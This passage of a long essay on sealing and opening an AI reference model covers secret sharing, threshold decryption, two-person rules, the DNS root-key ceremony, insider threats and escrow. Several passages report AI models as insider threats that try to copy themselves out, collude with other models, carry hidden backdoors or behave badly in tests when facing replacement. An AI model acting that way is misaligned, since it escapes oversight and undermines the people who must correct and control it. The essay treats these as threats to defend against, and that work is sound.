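Benaloh and colleagues suggest giving the shares to attested machines, computers whose hardware proves which software they are running. Such a machine can delete an old share and sign a statement that it has done so. An administrator might avoid the deletion by falsely reporting that a machine had failed, so the remaining machines must refresh their shares without it. The scheme depends on the hardware working as advertised, and these protected processors have a long history of side-channel leaks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing or power use.

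Adding a custodian is simpler. If k stays the same, a new share is another point on the curve, such as q(6) = 13 on the original one, and the existing custodians can compute it together without revealing their shares to one another. Changing k requires a new polynomial of a different degree, and the warning about old shares applies again, because if the group moves from 4-of-7 to 5-of-7, any four surviving shares from the earlier division still open the model.

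### Decrypting without reassembling the key

In Shamir's plain scheme, the custodians bring their shares together on a machine that rebuilds the key and could leak it. In a threshold scheme, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the term, several parties carry out an operation such as decryption together while the key remains divided.

The group's public key is 23, which is 8¹¹ modulo 103. To lock a file key, the sealing machine picks a random number, say 2. It stores 8² = 64 beside the encrypted model and disguises the file key with 23², which leaves 14. To open the model, custodians 1, 2 and 3 each raise 64 to the power of their own share and send back the remainders 79, 66 and 79. The machine combines these with the weights 3, −3 and 1, now used as exponents:

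79³ × 79 ÷ 66³ = 14 (modulo 103).

With 14 the machine removes the disguise from the file key. The custodians' shares have never left their own devices.

If the custodians hold several originals or checkpoints sealed under the same public key, they can open one without exposing the rest. The benefit is smaller for a single model, because the machine that opens it gets the file key and the weights anyway. After opening it, the custodians should assume that the file key may have leaked and choose a new one.

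Joint decryption also requires each custodian to know what they are decrypting. Benaloh and colleagues think that probably nobody would notice if an election authority asked its trustees for a few extra decryptions. Those trustees usually run software from one supplier and press the buttons that officials tell them to press. A model's custodians could instead check what they are decrypting by comparing the locked file key with a fingerprint in the public log before they respond.

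Standards for these methods are still in preparation. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) sets out the final terms on which NIST will collect schemes, and NIST scheduled 24 preview talks for 30 September and October 2026. According to ICMC's *Threshold Cryptography* (2026), the process will build a public body of reference material. Custodians sealing a model today must choose between a simple method that rebuilds the key and more capable methods with much more code to inspect. Benaloh and colleagues say that key generation for a scheme in which everyone must take part fits in a dozen lines of Python, while even an expert might be uncomfortable reviewing a full threshold version during the ceremony.

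### The election that nobody could count

In 2025, a lost key prevented the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a leading body of academic cryptographers, from counting the votes in an election. According to Turner, in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, members voted from 17 October to 16 November for three directors and four officers, using an online system called Helios. Three trustees each held a private key, and nobody could count the votes without all three. Two trustees supplied what the system needed, but the third had lost the key. The announcement reproduced by Gutmann (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

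The IACR voided the election and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates. The trustee resigned. For the second vote, the association adopted a 2-of-3 threshold and clearer written procedures for looking after keys.

It had required all three keys so that no two trustees could collude. heise online's *WTF* notes that the cryptographers seem to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. Benaloh and colleagues had already described this weakness in Helios, along with a remedy that needs no new mathematics. Three trustees sit around a table and each gives a copy of their key to the person on the left, so that any two of them hold all three keys.

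The 2-of-3 rule gives up the protection against two colluding trustees that the association originally wanted. Commenters on *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) noticed this, and one proposed a 3-of-5 rule, which tolerates two lost keys and two dishonest trustees.

For the IACR, the accident meant a second vote and about a month's delay. After a similar accident, custodians of a reference model could approve a new model, but they could no longer compare their enforcers with the old one.

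A rule that requires every share may also fail to protect secrecy. Benaloh and colleagues note that when a volunteer loses a key, people tend to blame the organiser and the technology supplier, which gives both a strong incentive to keep secret copies of all the keys as insurance. If they do, one office can open everything, and the trustees don't know that it can.

### Choosing k and n

The custodians can estimate both dangers with a short calculation. Suppose that each share has a 5% chance of loss and a separate 5% chance of theft, counting a successful bribe as theft, and that what happens to one share has no bearing on the others. Under a k-of-n rule, the loss of n − k + 1 shares locks everyone out, and the theft of k shares lets the thief in. If p is the chance for a single share, the chance that this happens to at least m of the n shares is

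Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i shares from n.

| Rule | Chance that losses lock everyone out | Chance that a thief can open the model |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| 3-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.019% | 0.019% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.38% | 0.0006% |

A 3-of-3 rule like the IACR's is nearly three times as likely to end in a lockout as giving the key to one person. Under a k-of-n rule, the risks of loss and theft are equal when n = 2k − 1, which Shamir recommends for protecting a key. Custodians who fear theft more than loss could choose 5-of-7 over 4-of-7, but then any three of them could block an opening, instead of any four. Shamir noted that a threshold lets a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block it.

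The risk depends on the period the 5% covers. If it covers one year and the custodians do nothing for ten, each share has a 40% chance of being lost, and the chance of a lockout under 4-of-7 rises to about 29%. If they check the shares every year, replace any that are missing and refresh the rest, the risk over the ten years is about 0.19%. The same figures apply to theft if each refresh makes previously stolen shares useless. Annual maintenance therefore reduces the risk about 150-fold, more than going from three custodians to seven does.

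These small numbers are correct only if the shares fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a single event makes four of the seven custodians lose their shares at once, such as a bug in a program they all use or an order from a government with power over them. Four lost shares are enough for a lockout, so the total risk rises from 0.019% to about 1.02%. Even if every custodian were perfectly careful, it would fall only to 1%. A lockout is therefore more likely with seven custodians exposed to such an event than with three whose shares fail independently.

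Elections show how easily the shares of a key can come to depend on one person or organization. Benaloh and colleagues describe a 2022 vote in Franklin County, Idaho, where officials used a threshold scheme and gave the trustees devices that opened only with their fingerprints. But officials then stored the devices and thumb drives with backup copies of the keys in safes that the election administrator controlled, so one dishonest administrator could have defeated the threshold. Swiss Post holds four of the keys for Swiss elections on machines with four different operating systems, so a flaw in one system should not expose all four keys. But the teams who run those machines all seem to work under Swiss Post, so pressure on that one employer could affect them all. The cantons hold further keys, which may provide more independence.

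The custodians would need different software suppliers, employers and buildings, and probably different countries, perhaps with a rule that shares must come from more than one bloc. Someone would then have to check which single events could affect four of the seven custodians, which matters more than whether there are seven custodians or nine.

### Cryptography that has to last for decades

Shamir's scheme rests on no unproven mathematical assumption. Three shares of a 4-of-7 key are consistent with every possible key, and no mathematical discovery can change that. Most other cryptography relies on problems that someone could solve given a very long time, as the computer scientist Daniele Micciancio explains in Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*. A better method may shorten that time, and people would have thirty years to look for one if the seal is meant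 to last that long.

The cipher on the model file carries such a risk, though a modest one as far as is now known. According to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography (PQC)*, ciphers of this kind already resist quantum computers, which can solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview improved the best known attack on a weakened form of AES-128, with 7 of its usual 10 rounds of scrambling. The full cipher remains unbroken. Even against the weakened form, the attack requires 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, while a 2-terabyte file contains only about 2³⁷ blocks, none of them chosen by the thief.

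The same model did more damage to HAWK, a newer design that is a candidate for a future signature standard and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, the model needed 60 hours of work to find an attack that roughly halved HAWK's key strength. For a long-lived seal, the speed is as worrying as the result, because years of human scrutiny may now be weaker evidence that a scheme will hold up.

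Public-key cryptography is the least certain part. Verifiable sharing and joint decryption commonly use it, as do the connections custodians might use to send each other new shares. Many older systems rely on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. In early December 2026, US agencies warned that unpublished AI discoveries had implications for cryptography now in use. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports that both browser makers are abandoning P-256, a common curve, although nobody has reported a practical break of it.

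The main replacements use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions where certain points are very hard to find. Two of NIST's standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices with a repeating structure that keeps them efficient. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means its running time grows much more slowly than exponentially with the size of the problem, though faster than any fixed power of that size.

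At the sizes in use, the new method is slower than attacks that cryptographers already knew. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the two standards, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*. But the panel expects people to improve the attack soon. Other results in the same release strengthened the case for lattices without the repeating structure. Anthropic lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to The Standard's *Anthropic says mathematical find raises questions about some forms of post-quantum encryption*.

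NIST responded on 3 December by reaffirming its confidence in the standards. According to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, it also promised a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms that quantum computers threaten, but has not yet given dates. This is more reassuring for a bank that can change its software in five years than for custodians who must protect a secret until the 2050s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*, says it would be "a miracle" if all current cryptography survived the advance of AI unscathed.

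Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that the review panel advises organisations to choose the highest security level they can, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and build systems that let them quickly replace any one scheme. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) calls the ability to make such replacements "crypto agility".

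Switching algorithms works well for signatures. If an algorithm begins to look weak, the approvers can re-sign the original's fingerprints with a new one while the old signature is still trustworthy. They could also start with SLH-DSA, a hash-based NIST standard that the lattice attack does not affect. Secrecy is harder to renew. Someone who copied the encrypted model in 2027 can keep that copy until the cipher or the public-key lock fails, and the custodians cannot protect it by re-encrypting the model later.

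Custodians of a model that must stay secret for decades are therefore safer using public-key methods sparingly. They can divide the file key with Shamir's plain scheme and hand over the shares in person. They should avoid ordinary verifiable sharing, which publishes a disguised copy of the key, because anyone who saved that copy could recover the key once the underlying problem became easy. To check the shares, they can instead use a method that disguises the scheme's coefficients so that they stay secret even then, and that relies on the hard problem only to stop the dealer from cheating when creating the shares. Or they can test several groups of shares on the sealing machine before it erases the key. They could also encrypt the file twice, with two unrelated ciphers and independent keys, so that a thief would have to break both.

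The custodians can even do without a cipher by applying Shamir's scheme to the model itself. Each custodian would then hold a 2-terabyte drive, and three stolen drives would reveal nothing about the weights, however skilled the thief was at mathematics. The sealing machine would need 6 terabytes of random numbers from a physical source, because numbers produced by a formula would make the secrecy depend on a mathematical assumption again. Every refresh would require rewriting all seven drives. Without an encrypted master file to copy freely, each drive would also need backups kept as secret as the drive itself. This inconvenience may be acceptable for an original that custodians expect to open only a few times in thirty years.

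## Two-person rules, opening ceremonies and the danger from insiders

A threshold guarantees that four key shares were used in an opening, but not that the four custodians understood what they were opening or acted freely. It also does not protect against people who hold no share but carry the drives, maintain the machines or write the software. Banks, armed forces and computer operators guard against such people with a two-person rule, under which nobody can reach a protected object or perform a dangerous act alone.

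### From bank vaults to computer systems

The best-known two-person rule requires two officers to turn their keys together to launch a nuclear missile. Such rules are older than nuclear weapons, according to Pedersen's *Two-Person Control* (2017), a history from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. In 1855, a British railway company carried gold in safes with two locks and arranged the keys so that nobody could open the safes on the train. Thieves stole the gold anyway. One employee gave them a wax impression of the first key, and the ringleader copied the second, which another employee kept in an unlocked cupboard. In 1904, a committee of American bankers recommended that companies open and close their vaults only with two people present.

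The earliest nuclear document that Pedersen found is a 1962 presidential memorandum about locks on weapons operated by NATO members. One aim was to protect the weapons from "an individual psychotic". Some later locks had a code in two halves, each set by a different person. The US Air Force also has "no-lone zones", where each person must know the work well enough to notice quickly if the other does something wrong. Neither a guard who only watches nor a custodian who cannot tell a correct opening from an incorrect one would meet that standard.

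San Francisco had no two-person rule for its computer network in 2008, when its only critical network administrator locked the city out for weeks and at first refused to hand over the access keys, even from jail. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* describes the usual safeguard, dual authorization, in which a system carries out certain commands only after two authorised people approve them. NIST suggests that organisations consider rotating this duty to reduce the risk of collusion, and tells them to consider the danger of delay when public safety requires an immediate response.

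Approval can become a habit, so some researchers have tried a stricter form of the two-person rule. In ISE-T, a system Pedersen describes, two administrators separately make the same change, and it takes effect only if their results match. The researchers asked users to plant a hidden way into the system, without specifying what kind. The users all chose different methods and places, so the system detected every attempt. Two administrators who had agreed on one method beforehand would have succeeded.

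### What a second person can stop

The two-person rule works well against mistakes and lone wrongdoers. If each of two people independently overlooks a wrong fingerprint one time in 20, both will overlook it only one time in 400. The rule fails when the two conspire, and rotation reduces that risk less than it may seem to.

Suppose a random draw picks two of eight employees to enter the storage room for each monthly check, and two of the eight are already working together. The chance that they are drawn as a pair is 1 in 28 in any month, about 35% over a year and about 99% over ten years. Rotation makes it harder for an insider to recruit a partner, but given enough time it will pair people who are already conspiring.

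The custodians could instead draw one person from each of two organisations with four employees each. Two conspirators with the same employer would never enter together, but if they had different employers, their chance of entering together would rise to 1 in 16. The method therefore helps only if conspiracies are more likely within an organisation than between two. Casinos seem to think so, as they have people from unrelated departments watch the counting of money, often with a state official, according to Pedersen.

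Criminals can also force honest people to cooperate. In the 1983 Brink's-Mat robbery near Heathrow Airport, two guards each knew part of the vault's combination. An insider told the robbers which two, and the robbers poured a flammable liquid over them until they gave in. In Belfast in 2004, a gang took relatives of two bank officials hostage, and the officials let the robbers take £26.5 million. Banks have long used time locks, which nobody can open before a set hour even with the right combination. A compulsory month between a public request and the opening of a model would also make coercion harder, because holding a family for a month is much more difficult than holding it for a night.

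A senior person can use rank to defeat the two-person rule without threatening anyone. In Pedersen's account of the 1999 EgyptAir Flight 990 crash, which Egyptian investigators blamed on a mechanical fault, a pilot ordered a younger first officer out of the cockpit and, once alone, put the aircraft into a dive that killed more than 200 people. No custodian should therefore have the power to dismiss or promote another who takes part in the same opening. Each custodian should also record a decision before hearing the others' decisions.

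Even honest, independent people can approve the wrong thing if they all rely on the same screen. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a wallet belonging to the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Several people had to approve each transfer, using web software from a supplier called Safe. The thieves had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page the approvers used. It displayed a routine transfer, but the command they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. More approvers would not have helped if they had relied on the same page.

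The remedy is for each custodian to check the request on equipment that shares as little as possible with the others'. They would bring computers from different suppliers and a paper copy of the fingerprint, taken from the public log well before the opening. They also have to compare all 64 letters and digits in which a 32-byte fingerprint is usually written. If they check only the first four and last four, as is tempting, an attacker could, after about 4 billion attempts, make an altered file that passes. Even for a 2-terabyte file, a single modern graphics card could finish in minutes, because the attacker needs to vary only the last few bytes and repeat only the last steps of the calculation.

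### The internet's root-key ceremony

The domain name system (DNS) translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use to find each other. Digital signatures let computers check that the translations are genuine, and these checks all depend on a single root key. As Kühne explains, the key's holder must keep it available for signing while protecting it from tampering. The holder is IANA, a unit of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names. About every three months, IANA's staff and outside representatives meet at one of two sites, in California and Virginia, and use the root key to sign the working keys for the next quarter. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), the participants include ICANN staff, external auditors, occasional guests and staff from Verisign, the company that submits the working keys.

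The key is inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs with the key without revealing it. IANA (2020) describes several layers of protection around the device. Two designated people must open the secure room together. Inside, the device is kept in a safe that only a designated controller can open. Seismic and other sensors monitor this safe. A second safe contains deposit boxes with the smartcards that activate the device. Each card is assigned to an outside representative, who takes the metal key to its box home after the ceremony.

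IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) currently requires three of seven representatives to activate the device and stay for as long as it is active. They must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN or Verisign. Rebuilding the key from encrypted backups after a disaster requires five of seven recovery shares. This threshold is higher because IANA should rarely need to rebuild the key, whereas the quarterly work has to continue even when some representatives are absent. Every year, the holders of the recovery shares must prove that they still have them. If IANA loses track of a backup while delivering it to a site, it must treat the new key as compromised and never use it.

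IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) assigns different people to be the ceremony's administrator, safe controllers, system administrator, and internal and external witnesses. They all follow a written script. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), the August 2026 ceremony was scheduled for four hours, followed by a discussion with attendees. IANA has published the planned script and an annotated copy, footage from three cameras, the logs of the computer and the signing device, and the computer's operating system with its hash. Outsiders can use these to check what people did and what software they used.

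Departures from the script are common. A representative writing for LACNIC (2025), the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, said the April 2025 ceremony was the first in two years without any. A script for opening a model should leave space to record departures, because participants who expect perfection may be tempted to hide them.

The representatives have less power than the threshold suggests. Their cards never leave IANA's building, and the published policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card. If representatives cannot attend, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open their deposit boxes. Staff who together control the building and both safes could therefore use the key without any representative. This would be hard to hide because of the sensors, cameras and damaged boxes,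 but the arrangement cannot prevent it. Model custodians who keep their key shares at home have a real veto, but the key cannot be recovered if four of the seven shares are lost.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

The ceremony's best-known failures were of availability. On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff doing routine maintenance found that a lock on one of the safes had failed. A locksmith spent 20 hours drilling it out, and the participants stayed three extra nights, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020). It was the first delay in ten years. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) says that the fault did not interrupt the service and that a complete replica of the site was available in Virginia. IANA reserved the day after the August 2026 ceremony in case of trouble.

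Two months after the safe jammed, the pandemic kept the representatives at home. ICANN's board warned of a "high risk of widespread outages" if too few people could meet, as Murphy (2020) reported in *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*. Under the emergency plan, four representatives wrapped their metal keys in opaque material and sent them in tamper-evident bags to ICANN staff, who would open the boxes while the representatives watched online. Only seven people would be in the facility, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. They would sign nine months of working keys at once instead of three, because nobody knew when a normal ceremony would be possible.

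When IANA first suggested using the cards without their holders in the room, Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the representatives. Davies, IANA's head, replied in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (2020) that confidence also came from letting anyone watch and having an outside audit. Viewers and auditors can expose misuse, but a representative who has mailed in a key can no longer stop the ceremony by refusing to hand it over.

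Custodians of a reference model could also do something similar to signing nine months of keys in advance. Each time they open the model, they could record its answers to many more questions than they currently need, so that later investigators could make some comparisons without another opening. The stored answers would need the same secrecy as the original test questions.

### Opening the example model

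Once an authorized person has approved an opening, the custodians of the 2-terabyte model could adapt the root-key ceremony as follows.

1. **Notice.** The administrator, who holds no key share, publishes the reason for the opening, the model's fingerprints and the date, at least 30 days ahead. The administrator gives the exact test questions only to the custodians and auditors.
2. **Participants.** A public random draw picks four custodians and two reserves. Outside witnesses attend, and nobody works for another participant.
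3. **Preparation.** The administrator publishes the script and the software for the opening. Each custodian computes the software's hash at home, on their own computer.
4. **Entry.** Two people from different organisations open the room. They compare the serial numbers on the sealed bags with the previous ceremony's record, and nobody is ever alone with the equipment.
5. **File check.** Each of the four custodians connects their own computer to the encrypted drive through a device that blocks writing, hashes the whole file, and compares the result with their paper copy.
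6. **Machine check.** The attested machine starts without a network connection and produces a signed statement of the software it is running. The custodians verify the statement on their own devices.
7. **Decision.** Each custodian privately records a yes or no. If all four agree, their devices carry out the joint decryption. A single no stops the opening, and the custodian need not explain it on camera.
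8. **Use.** The machine checks the fingerprint of the decrypted package and signs the result for the custodians to verify. The operators then run only the listed questions. Two people inspect the answers before they leave the room on a write-once disc.
9. **Closing.** The operators encrypt the model under a new file key, and the custodians verify the new encrypted file. The operators then wipe the machine and destroy any working drives, and everyone signs the new bags.
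10. **Publication.** The administrator publishes the annotated script, the recordings and the logs, without the secret questions and answers. An outside auditor receives the complete record.

The root-key ceremony is practical evidence that the notice, script, divided roles, sealed bags and publication work. Nobody appears to have tried the other steps together on a model of this size. The most important difference is that the root key is only 2,048 bits long and stays in a device built to sign with it, whereas a trillion weights have to pass through the memory of a much larger and more complicated computer. Even a perfectly run ceremony will not prevent theft if that computer leaks the weights.

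The safeguards also cost more than money:

| Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|
| Second person for each task | At least twice the staff time, and one more person who could misuse access |
| Rotation and random draws | More people to train and vet, and more people who know the site |
| 30 days' notice | No quick opening in a crisis, and a warning to anyone who wants to interfere |
| Separate computers | At least four hours to hash the file four times in a row, plus the upkeep of each device |
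| Outside witnesses | Travel, and time to teach them what a wrong step looks like |
| Cameras and published logs | Criminals can learn the participants' identities and the layout of the room |
| Spare site and equipment | A second set of everything, including another place to guard |

If ten people each spend two days at the site and two days travelling, a single opening takes 40 person-days. That is practical for a few openings a decade but not for a weekly check of the enforcers.

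Biological laboratories have resisted the two-person rule for similar reasons. Pedersen cites reports that the rule was very expensive, that laboratories were too small for extra people, and that the second person was exposed to the same physical danger. Some experts preferred video monitoring. After a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner in 2015, European pilots objected to having a crew member enter the cockpit whenever a pilot left, because that person might have passed fewer checks. A second custodian likewise improves security only if their vetting and training are as good as the first custodian's.

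### Insiders at AI companies

AI companies provide some evidence about how serious the threat is, but not enough to calculate a rate. Banerjee and Aarne name insiders as one of four main threats to the integrity of AI systems, along with nation-states, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents. These groups overlap. In their fictional attack, foreign spies send deceptive messages to an AI company's employees and steal several engineers' login details, so the company's computers would treat the spies as trusted staff.

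Senior executives are a special case because they can change the policy that requires a safeguard or order employees to bypass it. NIST allows organisations to override access controls in situations such as a threat to human life, if they define the conditions and roles in advance and log each use. Even a logged override would be dangerous for a reference model, because nobody can recall stolen weights. It should also be unnecessary, because one authorised person should be able to pause the enforcers immediately if they begin to do harm. The custodians can then open the original at the normal pace to find out what changed.

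RAND, a US research organisation, has defined five security levels for protecting model weights. A system at level 3 can probably stop cybercrime groups or insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, and level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3.

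Even that may be generous where contractors are involved. The same essay describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor, on the day the model's limited release began. For a sealed model, the firm that services the locks and the supplier of the ceremony software both count as insiders, even if neither holds a key share.

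Someone who services the ceremony room could hide a recording device in it, so custodians should never speak a passphrase or key share aloud. The root-key ceremony largely avoids this problem because IANA already publishes the script, the footage and even the PIN.

Successful insiders may also go unnoticed. In 2009, a researcher took 22 vials from Canada's high-security microbiology laboratory, and Pedersen reports that senior officials did not know the vials were missing until US customs officers found them nearly four months later. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing would be missing. The earlier calculation for key shares assumed a 5% chance of theft, and these incidents do not provide a measured figure to replace it.

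Background checks reduce the risk by an uncertain amount. Pedersen describes a casino security technician who passed the casino's checks and later took more than $1 million from its vault at gunpoint. A representative of a credit-checking company told Oregon legislators in 2010 that it had no research linking credit reports to the likelihood of fraud. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory vets staff who handle dangerous biological agents more thoroughly, with a psychological evaluation every year, but one of its managers said that such measures make it hard to keep talented researchers. Custodians should have less trouble keeping staff, because they need only a few dozen trusted people and can pay them well.

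Level 5 would be much harder for a working AI company to reach. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of it. The task force wants US AI companies to be able to reach level 5 within three to six months of deciding to. One of its working groups deals with personnel. The first version of a level 5 standard focuses on buildings, hardware and organisational skills that take years to prepare, and aims to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. An unused model in a disconnected vault is easier to protect than a data centre where many employees work every day, but this advantage disappears during an opening, when the custodians need large modern machines from the same suppliers as everyone else.

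### AI tools as insiders

Custodians will probably use AI tools to review software, translate scripts or watch camera footage. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that an AI company's internal models could become insider threats, for instance by trying to copy themselves out of the company's systems. It recommends that companies examine what each model can access, and that anyone using AI to assess other models guard against collusion between the models. The danger is greater for a reference model, because an AI tool that shares its origins with the enforcers may also share the fault that the opening is supposed to reveal.

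AI tools can also make supposedly independent custodians depend on one source. If all seven ask the same assistant whether the opening software is safe, they are in much the same position as Bybit's approvers. They should use tools from different developers and have at least one person read the critical code. No AI tool should hold a key share or count as an approver. A custodian needs only a short program and a sheet of paper to compare two fingerprints.

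Banning AI tools entirely would also have a drawback, because they may find flaws that human reviewers miss. A sensible compromise is to allow them during the 30 days of preparation, when people have time to check their findings, and keep them out of the room during the ceremony. The original would then be the only AI system running there. Because it might contain a hidden backdoor, it should have no network connection and no ability to run commands, and the custodians should not let its answers change the script while it is open.

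## Escrow with an independent holder

Openings may be years apart, and between them someone has to store the encrypted model and release it only on agreed conditions. Software buyers have long had a similar problem. A tax office may depend on a program that only its supplier can repair, because only the supplier has the source code, the version programmers can read and edit. The usual remedy is escrow, which means depositing a copy of the source code with an independent holder. SCL's *Software Escrow* explains that three parties sign the agreement: the supplier, the escrow agent who holds the deposit, and the end user who may need it.

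VITA's *Guidance on Source Code Escrow and Escrow Agreements* (2025), written for public bodies in the US state of Virginia, contains a model clause that requires the supplier to deposit the source code, a list of every tool and script with its version, and enough documentation for a stranger to maintain the software without help. The supplier must do the same for every later version. The escrow agent releases the deposit if the supplier goes bankrupt, breaks the contract, stops doing business normally, or fails to provide support for 60 days.

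The parties may disagree about whether any of this has happened. NCC Group's *Negotiating a software escrow agreement*, from a company that holds such deposits, advises them to agree in advance how long the vendor has to fix a fault before the deposit is released. If the dispute continues, a typical term in Law Insider's *Escrow Agent Not a Party Sample Clauses* lets the agent refrain from doing anything except keeping the deposit safe until the other parties all agree in writing or a court issues a final judgment.

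### Testing the deposit

Even an honest supplier can deposit something useless, for example by forgetting a library the program needs. VITA's clause therefore gives the agent 30 days to test each deposit. Most of the tests have a close equivalent for a reference model.

| Test | For software | For a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| File list | Catalogue the files and confirm that they are readable and free of viruses | Compare every file with the manifest |
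| Inventory | Look for the build instructions and all other necessary materials | Look for all seven parts, from the weights to the approval record |
| Compile | Rebuild the program from the deposit | Start the model on a clean machine, using only the deposit |
| Binary comparison | Compare the rebuilt program with the one the customer runs | Compare the weights with those of the approved enforcer |
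| Full usability | Run the program in the customer's environment | Ask the recorded test questions and compare the answers |

A complete, readable copy of the wrong program would pass the file list test and probably the compile test. The mistake would be found only by comparing it with the customer's own copy.

In VITA's file list test, the escrow agent also confirms that it holds the keys to any encrypted deposit. The holder of a sealed model should not have the keys, so auditors have to run the later tests before encryption and repeat them whenever the custodians open the model.

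### Where the software contract stops fitting

A software customer has a licence, notices quickly when the program fails, and can afford to sue. The people whom AI enforcers protect have none of these advantages, so a regulator would probably have to act as the beneficiary for them. The regulator should also have a licence. VITA's *Source code escrow* notes that US bankruptcy law allows enforcement of an escrow agreement that is incidental to an intellectual property licence. An agreement without a licence might not have that protection. The developer could grant the regulator a licence only to run the model for comparison.

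Release also has to work differently than it does for source code. A customer who receives source code keeps it, but a regulator who received the weights could lose or misuse them, so it would be safer to release only the model's answers. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial of this by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, which builds privacy software. They put a model and a set of biology questions in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hid the weights from the institute and the questions from Anthropic. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours. The model, GPT-2, and the questions were both public stand-ins, so nobody had a reason to attack the enclave. The trial shows that the procedure is workable, but it is weak evidence that an enclave could protect a trillion valuable weights.

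Ordinary escrow is designed to guard against a supplier that fails, but the depositor of a reference model may be suspected of cheating. This is the hardest difference between the two. In Virginia, the supplier hires the agent, prepares the deposit and helps to correct any faults the tests find. If a developer's enforcers had begun to overlook the developer's own rogue systems, each of these tasks would help the developer hide this. The standstill during disputes would also help, because the developer could refuse to sign and then spend years in court.

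VITA wants the deposit to include the most current version, but a reference model that is updated along with the deployed one can't be used to detect drift. The holder should therefore store each newly approved version separately and never overwrite an old one, even to correct a mistake.

No contract can reliably keep the model secret from its developer, because the developer may have kept a copy. Escrow protects only the model's integrity and availability against the developer.

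### Leaving the original with its developer

The developer already has the file, the machines to run it and the staff who understand it. Leaving the original with the developer costs little and creates no new copy that could be stolen.

Anthropic made a public promise of roughly this kind in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025). It said it would preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or deploys for significant internal use for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Its reasons were that some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, models might conceivably have interests of their own, and some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. Anthropic also interviews each model before retiring it and keeps the record. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to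 go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Anthropic did not design the commitment for policing AI systems, and it would need additions to serve that purpose. It covers weights and interview reports but does not mention the serving software or settings. It gives outsiders no right to have an old model run and no way to check that the weights still exist, although public proofs that a file is still held would help with checking. The commitment also lasts only as long as the company, but an independent copy would matter most after the company is gone.

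The developer and an independent holder can each keep a copy. If both copies match the fingerprint signed at approval, investigators can use the developer's copy for routine work and leave the independent holder's copy sealed.

### What happened to Character.AI's models

Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. Disney had already hired most of Character.AI's employees, which suggests that the buyer of a failed company's weights may not get the people who know how to run them.

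Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that Character.AI offered its AI models, training datasets and users' private conversations for sale or licence. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* points out that companies commonly protect weights as trade secrets, if they protect them at all. A buyer of weights therefore has a financial reason to refuse later inspections.

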